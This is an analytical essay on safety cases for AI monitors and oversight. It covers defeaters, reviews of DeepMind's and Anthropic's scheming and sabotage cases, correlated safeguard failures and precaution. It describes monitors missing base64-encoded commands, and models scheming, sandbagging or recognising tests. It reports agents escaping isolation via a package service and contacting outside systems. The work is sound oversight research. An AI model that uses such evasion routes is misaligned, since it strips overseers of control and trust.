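Whoever wants to operate the system writes the safety case, and someone else, often a regulator, decides whether to accept it. If the regulator or other reviewer remains in doubt, the operator can't go ahead. A record with no observed failures is therefore not enough by itself. The operator can offer it as evidence, but has to explain why failures would have shown up in it.

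*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted them in 1965. Car makers, hospitals and offshore oil operators have since adopted them too. Regulators who use safety cases generally set a goal and let the operator show how it will meet it, instead of prescribing particular equipment. This approach suits AI, since nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules, but it also lets operators choose an argument that makes their system look good.

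As in the Dutch manslaughter trial, a critic with a specific doubt has to give some support for it before the operator must respond. For example, the operator doesn't have to answer a suspicion that all the logs are forged unless there is some reason to take it seriously.

A safety case also covers only the use and setting it describes. A case for a monitor that watches a coding agent does not allow the company to use the same monitor on an agent that answers customers' emails.

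### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers often divide a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the monitor misses at most 1 percent of harmful actions". Evidence includes test results, logs and inspections. An argument is the reasoning for why evidence or smaller claims justify a claim. The author starts with one top-level claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

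Suppose a company wants to stop having people read its coding agent's sessions and rely on the monitor in version B, which flagged all 300 harmful actions that independent investigators confirmed. The company decides that it can tolerate 5 unflagged harmful actions per million. Its top-level claim is that the monitor will pass no more than that over the next six months, while the current agent works on the company's internal code. A short case might look like this:

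| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses at most 1 percent of harmful actions | It flagged all 300 that the investigators confirmed | If the 300 came from separate incidents, a worse monitor would probably have missed at least one |
| The agent takes at most 500 harmful actions per million | The investigators confirmed 300 in the last million, and found 70 of 100 that testers planted | If they find at least 60 percent of real ones too, there were at most 500 |
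| Neither figure will get worse within six months | The agent, the monitor and the tasks will stay the same | Changes in these are the main known reasons for the figures to change |

One percent of 500 is 5, so the three claims together support the top-level claim.

Authors often leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that gives evidence for its claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence supports the claim. In the safety case for the monitor, the third column contains most of what a critic would dispute. A reader who saw only the first two columns might not notice that the case depends on real harmful actions being about as easy to find as planted ones.

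Doubts about separate claims also add up. An assessor who is 95 percent sure of each of the three claims, but doesn't know how their errors are related, can justify only 85 percent confidence that all three are true. With 20 such claims she could justify none, because 20 doubts of 5 percent add up to 100 percent.

### Defeaters and counter-cases

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, which requires authors to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, whether or not the claim is true. The distinction comes from the philosopher John Pollock.

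A rebutting defeater could come from a test in which the monitor misses 12 of 20 harmful commands encoded in base64. If the agent issues 10 such commands per million actions over the next six months, the monitor will pass about 6, which already exceeds the limit of 5. The company would then have to fix the monitor, block encoded commands or give up the claim. A changed monitor would also need new evidence.

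One undercutting defeater is the possibility that the investigators overlooked 200 harmful actions per million. These are probably subtler than the 300 they found, so the monitor's perfect score on the 300 is weak evidence that it would catch them. Nobody has shown whether it does. If it catches only half, it passes 100 harmful actions per million, which is 20 times the limit. The company could audit 30,000 randomly chosen actions that the monitor passed. If the auditors can recognise harmful actions and find none, a rate of 100 per million becomes unlikely. By the rule of three, the company would need to audit 600,000 actions to show directly that the rate is at most 5 per million.

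Assurance 2.0 aims for what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Small doubts can remain. For example, if one of the 300 confirmed actions turned out to be harmless, the bound on the miss rate would barely change. But the author has to write down each remaining doubt, estimate the risk it leaves, and get an authorized person to accept that risk.

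Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. For the monitor, a reviewer might argue that the company plans to replace its agent within three months, that new agents tend to misbehave in new ways, and that only people reading sessions are likely to notice. The counter-case would combine doubts that look minor individually, and the reviewer wouldn't have to prove that the monitor will fail.

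### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Escaped fuel had probably reached a hot-air pipe. Design decisions made decades earlier had put the pipe where fuel could touch it.

The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the preceding few years, and it was supposed to find dangers of this sort. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review of the accident, reported in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. BAE Systems had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, and hadn't made this clear to its customer.

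Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so drawing up the safety case became a matter of paperwork. A hot-air pipe on another Nimrod had ruptured in flight in November 2004, which he thought should have served as a warning.

Thirty years of flying was evidence that such fires were rare. The safety case should have added to that evidence by finding hazards that hadn't yet caused an accident, but confidence in the record made people search less carefully, so it added little. The same could happen at an AI company that asks for a safety case after its monitor has run for a year without a known miss, because the engineers who write it will probably believe they already know the answer. The company could avoid this by asking for the case before the monitor goes into use, or by giving the search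 to people who don't know the monitor's record.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.
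2. The model lacks at least one of these.

If both parts are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the second part with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this case using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the meaning of the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The paper includes no reply from the company.

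The reviewers praised the case for its clear claim and structure, its thoughtful tests, and the public release of those tests. They found it more open about its possible defeaters than most public justifications for releasing AI models. DeepMind had also made its task easier by avoiding the question of whether the model was aligned.

They judged that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims, such as that the model doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on these particular tasks. They found only weak support for the claims that matter in deployment, namely that the model lacks the stealth and awareness it would need there. Most of the support came from two stealth tests. In one, the model had to cover up its actions from start to finish, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past a classifier. An expert at deception should have done better than Gemini did on both.

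The situational-awareness tests were less varied than their number suggested. In nine of the eleven, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. Barrett and colleagues counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. To see how much this matters, suppose that failing each test is 1.5 times as likely if the model lacks situational awareness. Eleven independent failures would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 86, which would raise someone's confidence that the model lacks it from 50 to 99 percent. Three would have a ratio of about 3.4 and raise it only to 77 percent. (The reviewers gave no figures of their own, because they thought any such numbers would be too subjective.)

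The reviewers also object that the case doesn't define severe harm or make clear whether "internal deployment" means use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They say DeepMind didn't show that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed, as a model might if it recognised a test. They add that no set of behavioural tests could justify such a critical decision without evidence about how the company handles model updates, protects its tests from tampering and responds to commercial pressure.

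Part of this criticism may be unfair. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or meant it as research, and they held it to the standard for a release decision. Some of the faults they list are departures from a format that Bloomfield helped to develop. But the missing definitions would matter in any format. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro also cites the document, so readers could easily take it as support for the release.

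DeepMind expected its argument to hold for successor models released within four months, and the review took three months. If every case needs a review like this one, reviewers will have to start before the model is finished.

### Whether human oversight would stop a misaligned model

The reviewers' most important objection concerns the first part of DeepMind's argument. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight already stops nearly all employees from causing severe harm, so a misaligned model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The whole case depends on this comparison, because Gemini's lack of skill provides little assurance if the oversight is too weak to stop an unskilled saboteur.

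Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind asserted this premise without demonstrating it. The diagram of the safety case lists threat modelling and examples as evidence, but DeepMind's paper contains no formal threat model, worked examples or data on this point. It has only a short paragraph stating that oversight has historically prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company.

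They also complain that nobody could check the premise, because the paper doesn't describe the oversight. It doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve or stop an action, how quickly they can step in, or how they would shut the model down. It also omits how many copies would run at once, which tools they could use, and how much they could do without permission.

Ordinary oversight of people has sometimes failed badly. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The reviewers, who also mention the French bank Société Générale, conclude that one change that passes review can cause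 severe harm without any expert deception.

These examples are uneven. Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold for severe economic harm. The trader behind Société Générale's losses hid his positions with fictitious trades, so he needed some stealth. CrowdStrike's failure was an accident, while DeepMind's argument is about a model that causes harm on purpose. Still, a saboteur could submit a change that looked like an honest mistake, and CrowdStrike's failure shows how much damage one such change can do before anyone reacts.

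Oversight that worked perfectly on people could still fail on AI systems. AI systems act faster than people and can produce more than anyone has time to read. Many copies of a model share the same weights, so they may all fail in the same way at once. A model might also be so good at coding or hacking that reviewers couldn't understand what it had done, even if it hid nothing.

The reviewers expect oversight of AI to be weaker in practice than oversight of employees. Companies save money by checking less, and people check less as they come to trust a system. Staff may remove permission steps that slow them down. Those who do check tend to accept a computer's suggestions, stop paying attention after many false alarms, and misjudge what an agent can access. In one DeepMind test, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without being caught.

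Oversight may also get worse over time. If AI systems help write the monitors, tests and logging software used to oversee later models, a misaligned model could weaken the safeguards on its successors. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind measure how well its own reviewers and monitors perform when something is actively trying to evade them.

DeepMind had anticipated several of these points. In its paper, it acknowledges that AI systems may act faster than people, have more opportunities to cause harm and receive weaker oversight for economic reasons. It calls these limitations important but expects the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimates the remaining risk nor explains why that risk is acceptable. They are right, even if their examples are unconvincing. They don't claim that Gemini would cause severe harm, and critics of a safety case don't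 have to. The burden of proof is on DeepMind because it made the claim about oversight, its conclusion depends on that claim, and it has the access needed to test it.

### Safe by design or safe because nothing went wrong

Many safety cases for AI rest mainly on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues object that such cases present a system as safe because its developer can't find any problems with it at release. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers do test how well an engine withstands a bird strike, but that test is one of many steps.

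On this view, a safety case should begin before the system exists and continue until its owner retires it. An AI developer would record the hazards it identified, the changes it made in response (such as removing information about weapons from the training data), and the risk that remained. For a monitor, this record might explain why the developer built it on a different model from the agent's, how the developer decided which harmful actions to include in training, and how it will notice if the monitor gets worse.

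This objection is largely correct, and it applies to the argument from no observed failures. A design decision can remove a type of failure that testers might never have found. For example, if software decodes every base64 command before the monitor reads it, the monitor no longer needs to be able to read base64.

The comparison with aviation is limited because engineers know enough about how metal cracks to predict what a thicker beam will do. AI developers know much less about how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, and mostly find out by testing. Feakins and colleagues cite the example of a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research reported cut scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Those percentages come from tests, so the evidence that the method worked has the same weaknesses as other evidence from testing finished models.

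### What AI companies have adopted

Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work is much like a safety case. It considers eight ways sabotage could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as inserting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of future models, and argues that the risk from each is low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agrees that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible" but finds several of the supporting claims weak.

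The weakest claim was that Opus 4.6 would very probably be unable to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR was uncertain about this, partly because the model may have recognised the tests as artificial. METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had at first said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

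METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. The clean record helped fill a gap in the argument. It is reasonable evidence about the model's ability, since some of its many users would probably have noticed and publicised a striking new skill, but much weaker evidence that the model wasn't quietly sabotaging anything, because successful sabotage wouldn't look like an incident. At the time, Anthropic was monitoring only about 10 percent of its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding tool, and METR recommended raising this to nearly 100 percent.

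METR had far better access than DeepMind's reviewers. It read an unredacted version of the report and asked more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic revised the report in response to a first review. METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. In return for this access, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and gave Anthropic the power to veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and the only redaction was to reword a minor point. But METR dropped some objections because of information that outsiders can't see, so readers have to trust its judgement on those. DeepMind's reviewers could publish freely but had to guess at much of what they were reviewing. In May, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and development.

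OpenAI has also begun to adopt safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, states that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. This extends the burden of proof to training, before anyone outside the company uses the model.

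In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the release. Insufficient evidence therefore counts against going ahead, as it should in a safety case. But the advisory group that may check these decisions is internal, and the committee that oversees them belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI both bears the burden of proof and decides whether it has met it.

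### From one component to the whole system

To show that a whole system is safe, a safety case needs claims about more than the monitor, such as how quickly people respond to its flags. Suppose the agent takes 300 harmful actions per million and the monitor flags 99 percent of them. The 3 it misses do damage, and so do about 30 more if people respond too late to a tenth of the flags. A perfect monitor would reduce the total only from about 33 to 30, while halving the number of late responses would reduce it to about 18. A safety case that covered only the monitor's accuracy would omit the larger problem, late responses.

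An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows that prompt detection doesn't guarantee a prompt response. An agent in training found a flaw in the system that translates internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. The incident would disprove a claim that the company stops such behaviour within minutes, but not a claim about the monitor's detection rate.

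Conversely, a component can be weak without making the system unsafe, for instance if the agent has no access to anything valuable. A critic who finds a fault in a monitor has therefore refuted a claim about the monitor, but still has to show that the system's safety depended on that monitor.

Combining components can also create abilities that none of them has alone. Barrett and colleagues described a typical AI deployment as having 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and noted that DeepMind had tested only the language model. A model with stored notes from earlier sessions could learn things about its situation that it couldn't have worked out in a single test. Software that splits a task into many small steps could make each step look harmless to a monitor. So a model that fails a test of stealth might still be part of a system that can evade its overseers.

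### Layers that fail together

Developers often answer doubts about one safeguard by pointing to the others. OpenAI's document describes four layers: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can access, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring, with people responding to what it finds. If one layer fails, another is supposed to prevent the harm, limit it or raise the alarm.

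How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose two monitors each miss a share m of harmful actions, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both monitors always miss the same actions. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If each monitor misses 5 percent, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Harmful actions that both miss |
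|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

A correlation of only 0.1 between the two monitors' misses nearly triples the share of harmful actions that get through. Much higher correlations are plausible. If neither monitor can read encoded commands, and these make up 4 percent of harmful actions, the monitors together will miss at least 4 percent, however different they are in other respects.

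Adding layers does little to prevent failures caused by a weakness that all the layers share. Four independent layers that each fail in 10 percent of attempts would all fail together in only 1 attempt in 10,000. If a shared weakness disables all four in 1 percent of attempts, they fail together about 100 times as often, and a fifth layer with the same weakness would hardly change that rate.

OpenAI found such a weakness in July 2026, when a model under test got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the model had access to an internal service for downloading software packages. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used this service to exchange messages, and the model also used it to reach the internet. The barrier between agents and the barrier to the internet had looked separate,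 but both depended on this service. In the September incident, containment failed again, but monitoring caught the failure because it was an independent layer. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent points.

Layers built from similar AI models are especially likely to share weaknesses. Anthropic had argued that a misaligned copy of Claude would struggle to spread its goals to other copies, because monitors watch the channels it would use. METR replied that a message capable of triggering misalignment in other copies might also affect the monitors. It recommended using several different language models for important reviews, with people checking their judgements. This should help, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may still miss the same problems, so a developer has to measure how often they do.

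Measuring how often two monitors miss the same harmful action takes a lot of data. If each monitor catches all 60 harmful actions in a test, the rule of three supports a miss rate of at most 5 percent for each. The owner can conclude from this that they jointly miss at most 0.25 percent only by assuming that they fail independently. Showing the joint figure directly would take about 1,200 harmful actions, with none missed by both. A check that needs less data is to run one monitor on actions the other is known to miss. If it normally catches 95 percent of harmful actions but only half of these, the two share a weakness, and the owner shouldn't multiply their miss rates in the safety case.

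### Whether safety cases bias their authors

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will notice and favour evidence that it is. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, because they would then look for different evidence and interpret it differently. The Nimrod's safety case illustrates her concern, because the people who prepared it already believed the aircraft was safe.

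Defenders of safety cases have adopted part of Leveson's advice. Assurance 2.0 makes authors search for defeaters, which are reasons their argument might be wrong, and Barrett and colleagues, citing Leveson, set out to show that DeepMind's system was not safe to deploy. They advise reviewers to form their own view of the dangers before reading the developer's. They also recommend listing the organisation as the case's author instead of named employees, so that people find it easier to give and accept criticism.

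These measures reduce the bias but don't remove it. DeepMind listed many good objections to its own argument and still kept its conclusion, so writing down doubts isn't enough if the author doesn't have to act on them. Reviewers who set out to break a case have the opposite bias, and with enough effort they can find a fault in any document. The rule that a doubt must be credible and able to change the conclusion lets both sides argue about whether each doubt meets that standard, not just about how many doubts there are.

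Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this. They object to AI researchers who recommend using risk cases alongside safety cases as if this were established practice. A new name probably wouldn't help much if the same people wrote the document for the same purpose.

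Ryan Greenblatt goes further. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases for advanced AI have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The danger is real, because someone who has to defend a conclusion may stop asking what would change it. A report that simply estimated the risk might be more honest.

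Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They blame the problem on what engineers call paper safety, in which the document only confirms a decision somebody has already made. Their reply describes how safety cases should work, but doesn't show that AI companies under pressure to release models will write them that way. Still, evidence alone doesn't settle whether to rely on a monitor. Somebody has to argue from the evidence to the decision, and critics can examine that argument more easily if it is written down.

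Whether the practice does more good than harm depends largely on how often reviewers accept safety cases for inadequate systems. Suppose reviewers accept every case for an adequate monitor and 90 percent of cases for inadequate ones. Acceptance should then raise someone's confidence in a monitor from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If reviewers accept only 20 percent of cases for inadequate monitors, it should raise that confidence to 83 percent. A company could find out which rate is closer to its reviewers' own by occasionally giving them a safety case for a monitor that it has secretly broken.

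## Precaution and the cost of being wrong

A reviewer can err by accepting a safety case for a monitor that doesn't work or by rejecting one for a monitor that does. Stricter reviewers accept fewer bad monitors but reject more good ones. How strict they should be depends on how bad each mistake would be, and test results alone can't determine that.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid weighing it. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles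 has no defects. The same test record might be good enough for a spam filter but not for a monitor that guards medical files.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a strong reason why scientists can't just report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide whether to act on it. Researchers make many uncertain choices before they have a result to report, and the people who use the result may never hear about those choices. Her argument is stronger than Rudner's, which was that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Rudner's argument isn't very convincing, since an engineer can also report how uncertain she is about her estimate.

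One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers three times. Among the 50 rats on the middle dose, they found tumours in 20 in 1978, in 27 when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked for another opinion in 1980, and in 9 when the paper industry asked for one in 1990. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result of the 1990 review. The more borderline growths a pathologist counts as cancer, the more the public is protected and the greater the risk of needless regulation.

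People who label an AI agent's actions must decide whether to count borderline ones as harmful. Suppose investigators confirm 300 harmful actions that a monitor flagged, and also find 20 borderline ones that it passed. The monitor missed nothing if the borderline actions count as harmless, but it missed 20 of 320, or about 6 percent, if they count as harmful. A company that reports only "300 out of 300" has counted them as harmless without disclosing it.

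Hiding the monitor's verdicts from the investigators would stop them from favouring it deliberately. But Douglas points out that blinding removes the problem only if borderline cases are spread evenly across the groups being compared. A monitor probably flags most of the obvious cases, so the borderline ones will be concentrated among the actions it passed. A lenient labelling rule would then make the monitor look better even if the investigators didn't know its verdicts. The owner can deal with this by reporting the miss rate under both a lenient and a strict rule.

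### The break-even failure rate

Suppose a company lets a program approve an AI agent's requests to change a database, which a person used to do. Each correct approval brings a benefit B, such as the staff time it saves, and each wrong one costs L. If a share f of the approvals are wrong, the average gain from each one is

(1 − f)B − fL

This is positive when

f < B / (B + L)

If a wrong approval does 1,000 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the program is worth using only if fewer than 1 in 1,001 of its approvals (about 0.1 percent) are wrong. By the rule of three, somebody would have to check about 3,000 approvals and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is that low.

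| Cost of a failure compared with the benefit of a success | Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | about 30 |
| 100 times | 1% | about 300 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% | about 3 million |

The choice of 95 percent confidence is a value judgement, and it can add further caution to a threshold that already accounts for the size of the loss. Someone who only wants the best average result should compare the threshold with the failure rate she expects, not with an upper bound. If she has no prior knowledge, the rule of succession gives an expected rate of 1/(n + 2) after n trials without a failure, so about 1,000 such trials would be enough. Requiring 3,000 may still be sensible, for instance because the owner chose the trials, but the size of L isn't a reason to do so.

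For a monitor, the relevant trials are harmful actions. Suppose a company has both a monitor and human reviewers, and is considering dropping the reviewers. Let B be the cost of reviewing one action, h the share of actions that are harmful, m the monitor's miss rate, and L the damage from a harmful action that nobody stops. If the reviewers would have caught everything the monitor missed, dropping them pays only when

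m < B / (hL)

Suppose reviewing an action costs 10 cents, 300 of every million actions are harmful, and each harmful action that isn't stopped does $10,000 of damage. The monitor can then miss up to 3.3 percent of harmful actions before the damage exceeds the cost of reviewing every action. The record in version B, 300 harmful actions without a miss, supports an upper bound of 1 percent on the miss rate, which is within that limit. If each missed action did $1 million of damage, the limit would be 0.033 percent, and the company would need a record of about 9,000 harmful actions without a miss. Two companies with the same monitor and record could therefore both be right to make opposite decisions, because a miss may do more damage at one of them.

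### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula helps little if nobody can put a limit on the loss. As L grows, the acceptable failure rate shrinks towards zero, and with an infinite loss no finite record would be long enough. The same reasoning would also forbid every other option that carries any chance of that loss, probably including those meant to prevent it.

Irreversible losses need special care even when they are finite. The formula offsets an occasional failure against the gains from thousands of successes, which assumes that the successes continue after the failure. If a failure would end them, L has to include the gains they would have produced. Suppose a wrong approval does 1,000B of direct damage and ends a project that would have produced gains of 9,000B. The total loss is 10,000B, so the acceptable failure rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, and the company needs 30,000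 clean trials instead of 3,000.

A company that counts only its own losses may also accept a failure rate that is too high for everyone else, even if its calculation is correct. If it pays only 1 percent of the damage when L is 1,000B, its own loss is 10B, so it will accept a failure rate of 9 percent and be satisfied with about 30 clean trials. This is a good reason not to let the company choose the standard of proof, even if it has to supply the evidence.

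The formula also assumes that only average losses matter. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs only $19.80 on average. People who feel this way about large losses will want a lower failure rate than the formula gives.

Sometimes nobody can estimate the failure rate. Decision theorists have proposed rules for such cases, but Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the rules can disagree. Suppose human reviewers cost $10 million a year and prevent all damage. Without them, a bad monitor would let through $15 million of damage and a good one none. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so the company should keep the reviewers, because losing $10 million is better than losing $15 million.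 The minimax regret rule measures how much worse each option could turn out than the best alternative, and picks the option for which that gap is smallest. Keeping the reviewers would waste $10 million if the monitor is good, while dropping them would cost $5 million more than keeping them if it is bad, so this rule would drop them.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner recommends maximin only when nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution costs almost nothing and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, and every alternative risks one. Steel objects that nearly any rule gives the same answer in such easy cases. Human review of an agent's work doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions, because it is expensive and reviewers miss things.

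### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle deals with dangers that nobody can yet measure well. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s and now appears in many international agreements, but people use the name for at least three different claims:

- **Uncertainty is no excuse for inaction.** The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.
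- **Uncertainty justifies action.** The Wingspread Statement of 1998 calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect. It doesn't require the threat to be serious or the precautions to be cost-effective.
- **The proponent must prove safety.** The same statement adds that the burden of proof belongs to whoever proposes an activity, not to the public.

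Suppose someone suspects that a monitor can't read base64. Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, the monitor's owner could not refuse an inexpensive fix merely because nobody has recorded a miss. Under the broader Wingspread claim, the owner would have to act on the suspicion, for example by blocking encoded commands. Under the burden-shifting version, the owner would have to show that the monitor catches encoded commands.

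The Wingspread Statement came from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others that the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) helped convene. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) explains that existing policies gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had harmed them. Under the new principle, those responsible for an activity would have to "vouch for its harmlessness". Almost no monitor could meet that standard literally, since every realistic monitor misses something. Sunstein observes that everything depends on what the party with the burden must show, which the statement doesn't specify.

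Sunstein does not object to the Rio version of the precautionary principle. He calls it a truism, but a useful one, because some people demand certainty before they will pay for a precaution. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

### Whether strong precaution forbids everything

Sunstein mainly criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever a plausible risk exists, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it gives no guidance because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks, so the principle forbids both. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from dangerous ones but delays others that would have saved lives, a problem known as drug lag. Similarly, a ban on nuclear power may lead a country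 to burn more coal.

Another of Sunstein's examples is a proposal to cut the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. Each year, the change would cost over $200 million and save between 5 and 112 lives. The head of the EPA worried that the expense could close some water companies, leaving their customers to dig private wells with even more arsenic. Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give clear advice only because people concentrate on one danger and overlook others. They also tend to mind losing something they have more than missing out on a benefit.

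Steel accepts that this is a serious problem and tries to solve it by requiring proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheaper of the precautions that pass this test. A rule that bans anything that might cause serious harm can't justify banning nuclear power if replacing it with coal might also cause serious harm. But a rule against plausible catastrophes might justify a carbon tax to limit climate change. Steel thinks climate change could be catastrophic, whereas an effective tax would cost an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent of the world's output by 2050.

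In a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Manson objects that Steel never explains what makes something a catastrophe, or how to compare an economic catastrophe with a medical one. Manson also thinks that Steel's approach counts the same harms repeatedly. Scientists would apply precaution when they judged the evidence, governments would apply it when they chose how to regulate, and regulators would apply it again in each decision. The same thing can happen with a monitor if investigators label every borderline action as harmful, statisticians report the upper bound, and managers then add a margin of their own. Each step may be defensible, but together they could lead people to reject a monitor they would have accepted if they had weighed the consequences only once.

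Steel's reply keeps the principle from contradicting itself but makes it less decisive. If every option could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, the consistency test rules them all out, and people still have to compare how likely the catastrophes are. For oversight components, though, the test is often enough to eliminate bad proposals.

### Switching off a weak monitor

A rule that a company should switch off any monitor that might let through a severely damaging action fails Steel's consistency test. An agent with no monitor might also take such an action, so the same rule would prohibit switching the monitor off. Keeping the monitor on while people continue to review the agent's work passes the test. So does stopping the agent, provided that nothing terrible would happen without it, which is probably true of an agent that writes internal software but might not be true of one that sends out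 ambulances. If both precautions would be adequate, the cheaper one is preferable on grounds of efficiency, and that will usually be continued review.

Suppose a critic shows that a monitor misses 90 of every 300 harmful actions. That is a poor result, but without the monitor all 300 would get through. The finding is a good reason for the company not to rely on the monitor, but it isn't a reason to turn it off.

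The comparison changes if the monitor replaced something better. Suppose people stopped reading the agent's sessions when the monitor arrived and would start again if it were removed. If they would catch 80 percent of harmful actions, only 60 would get through, so removing the monitor would be an improvement. Keeping the monitor and bringing back the reviewers would be better still, as long as trusting the monitor didn't make the reviewers careless. Anyone who proposes withdrawing an oversight component therefore has to describe what will replace it and provide some evidence about the replacement.

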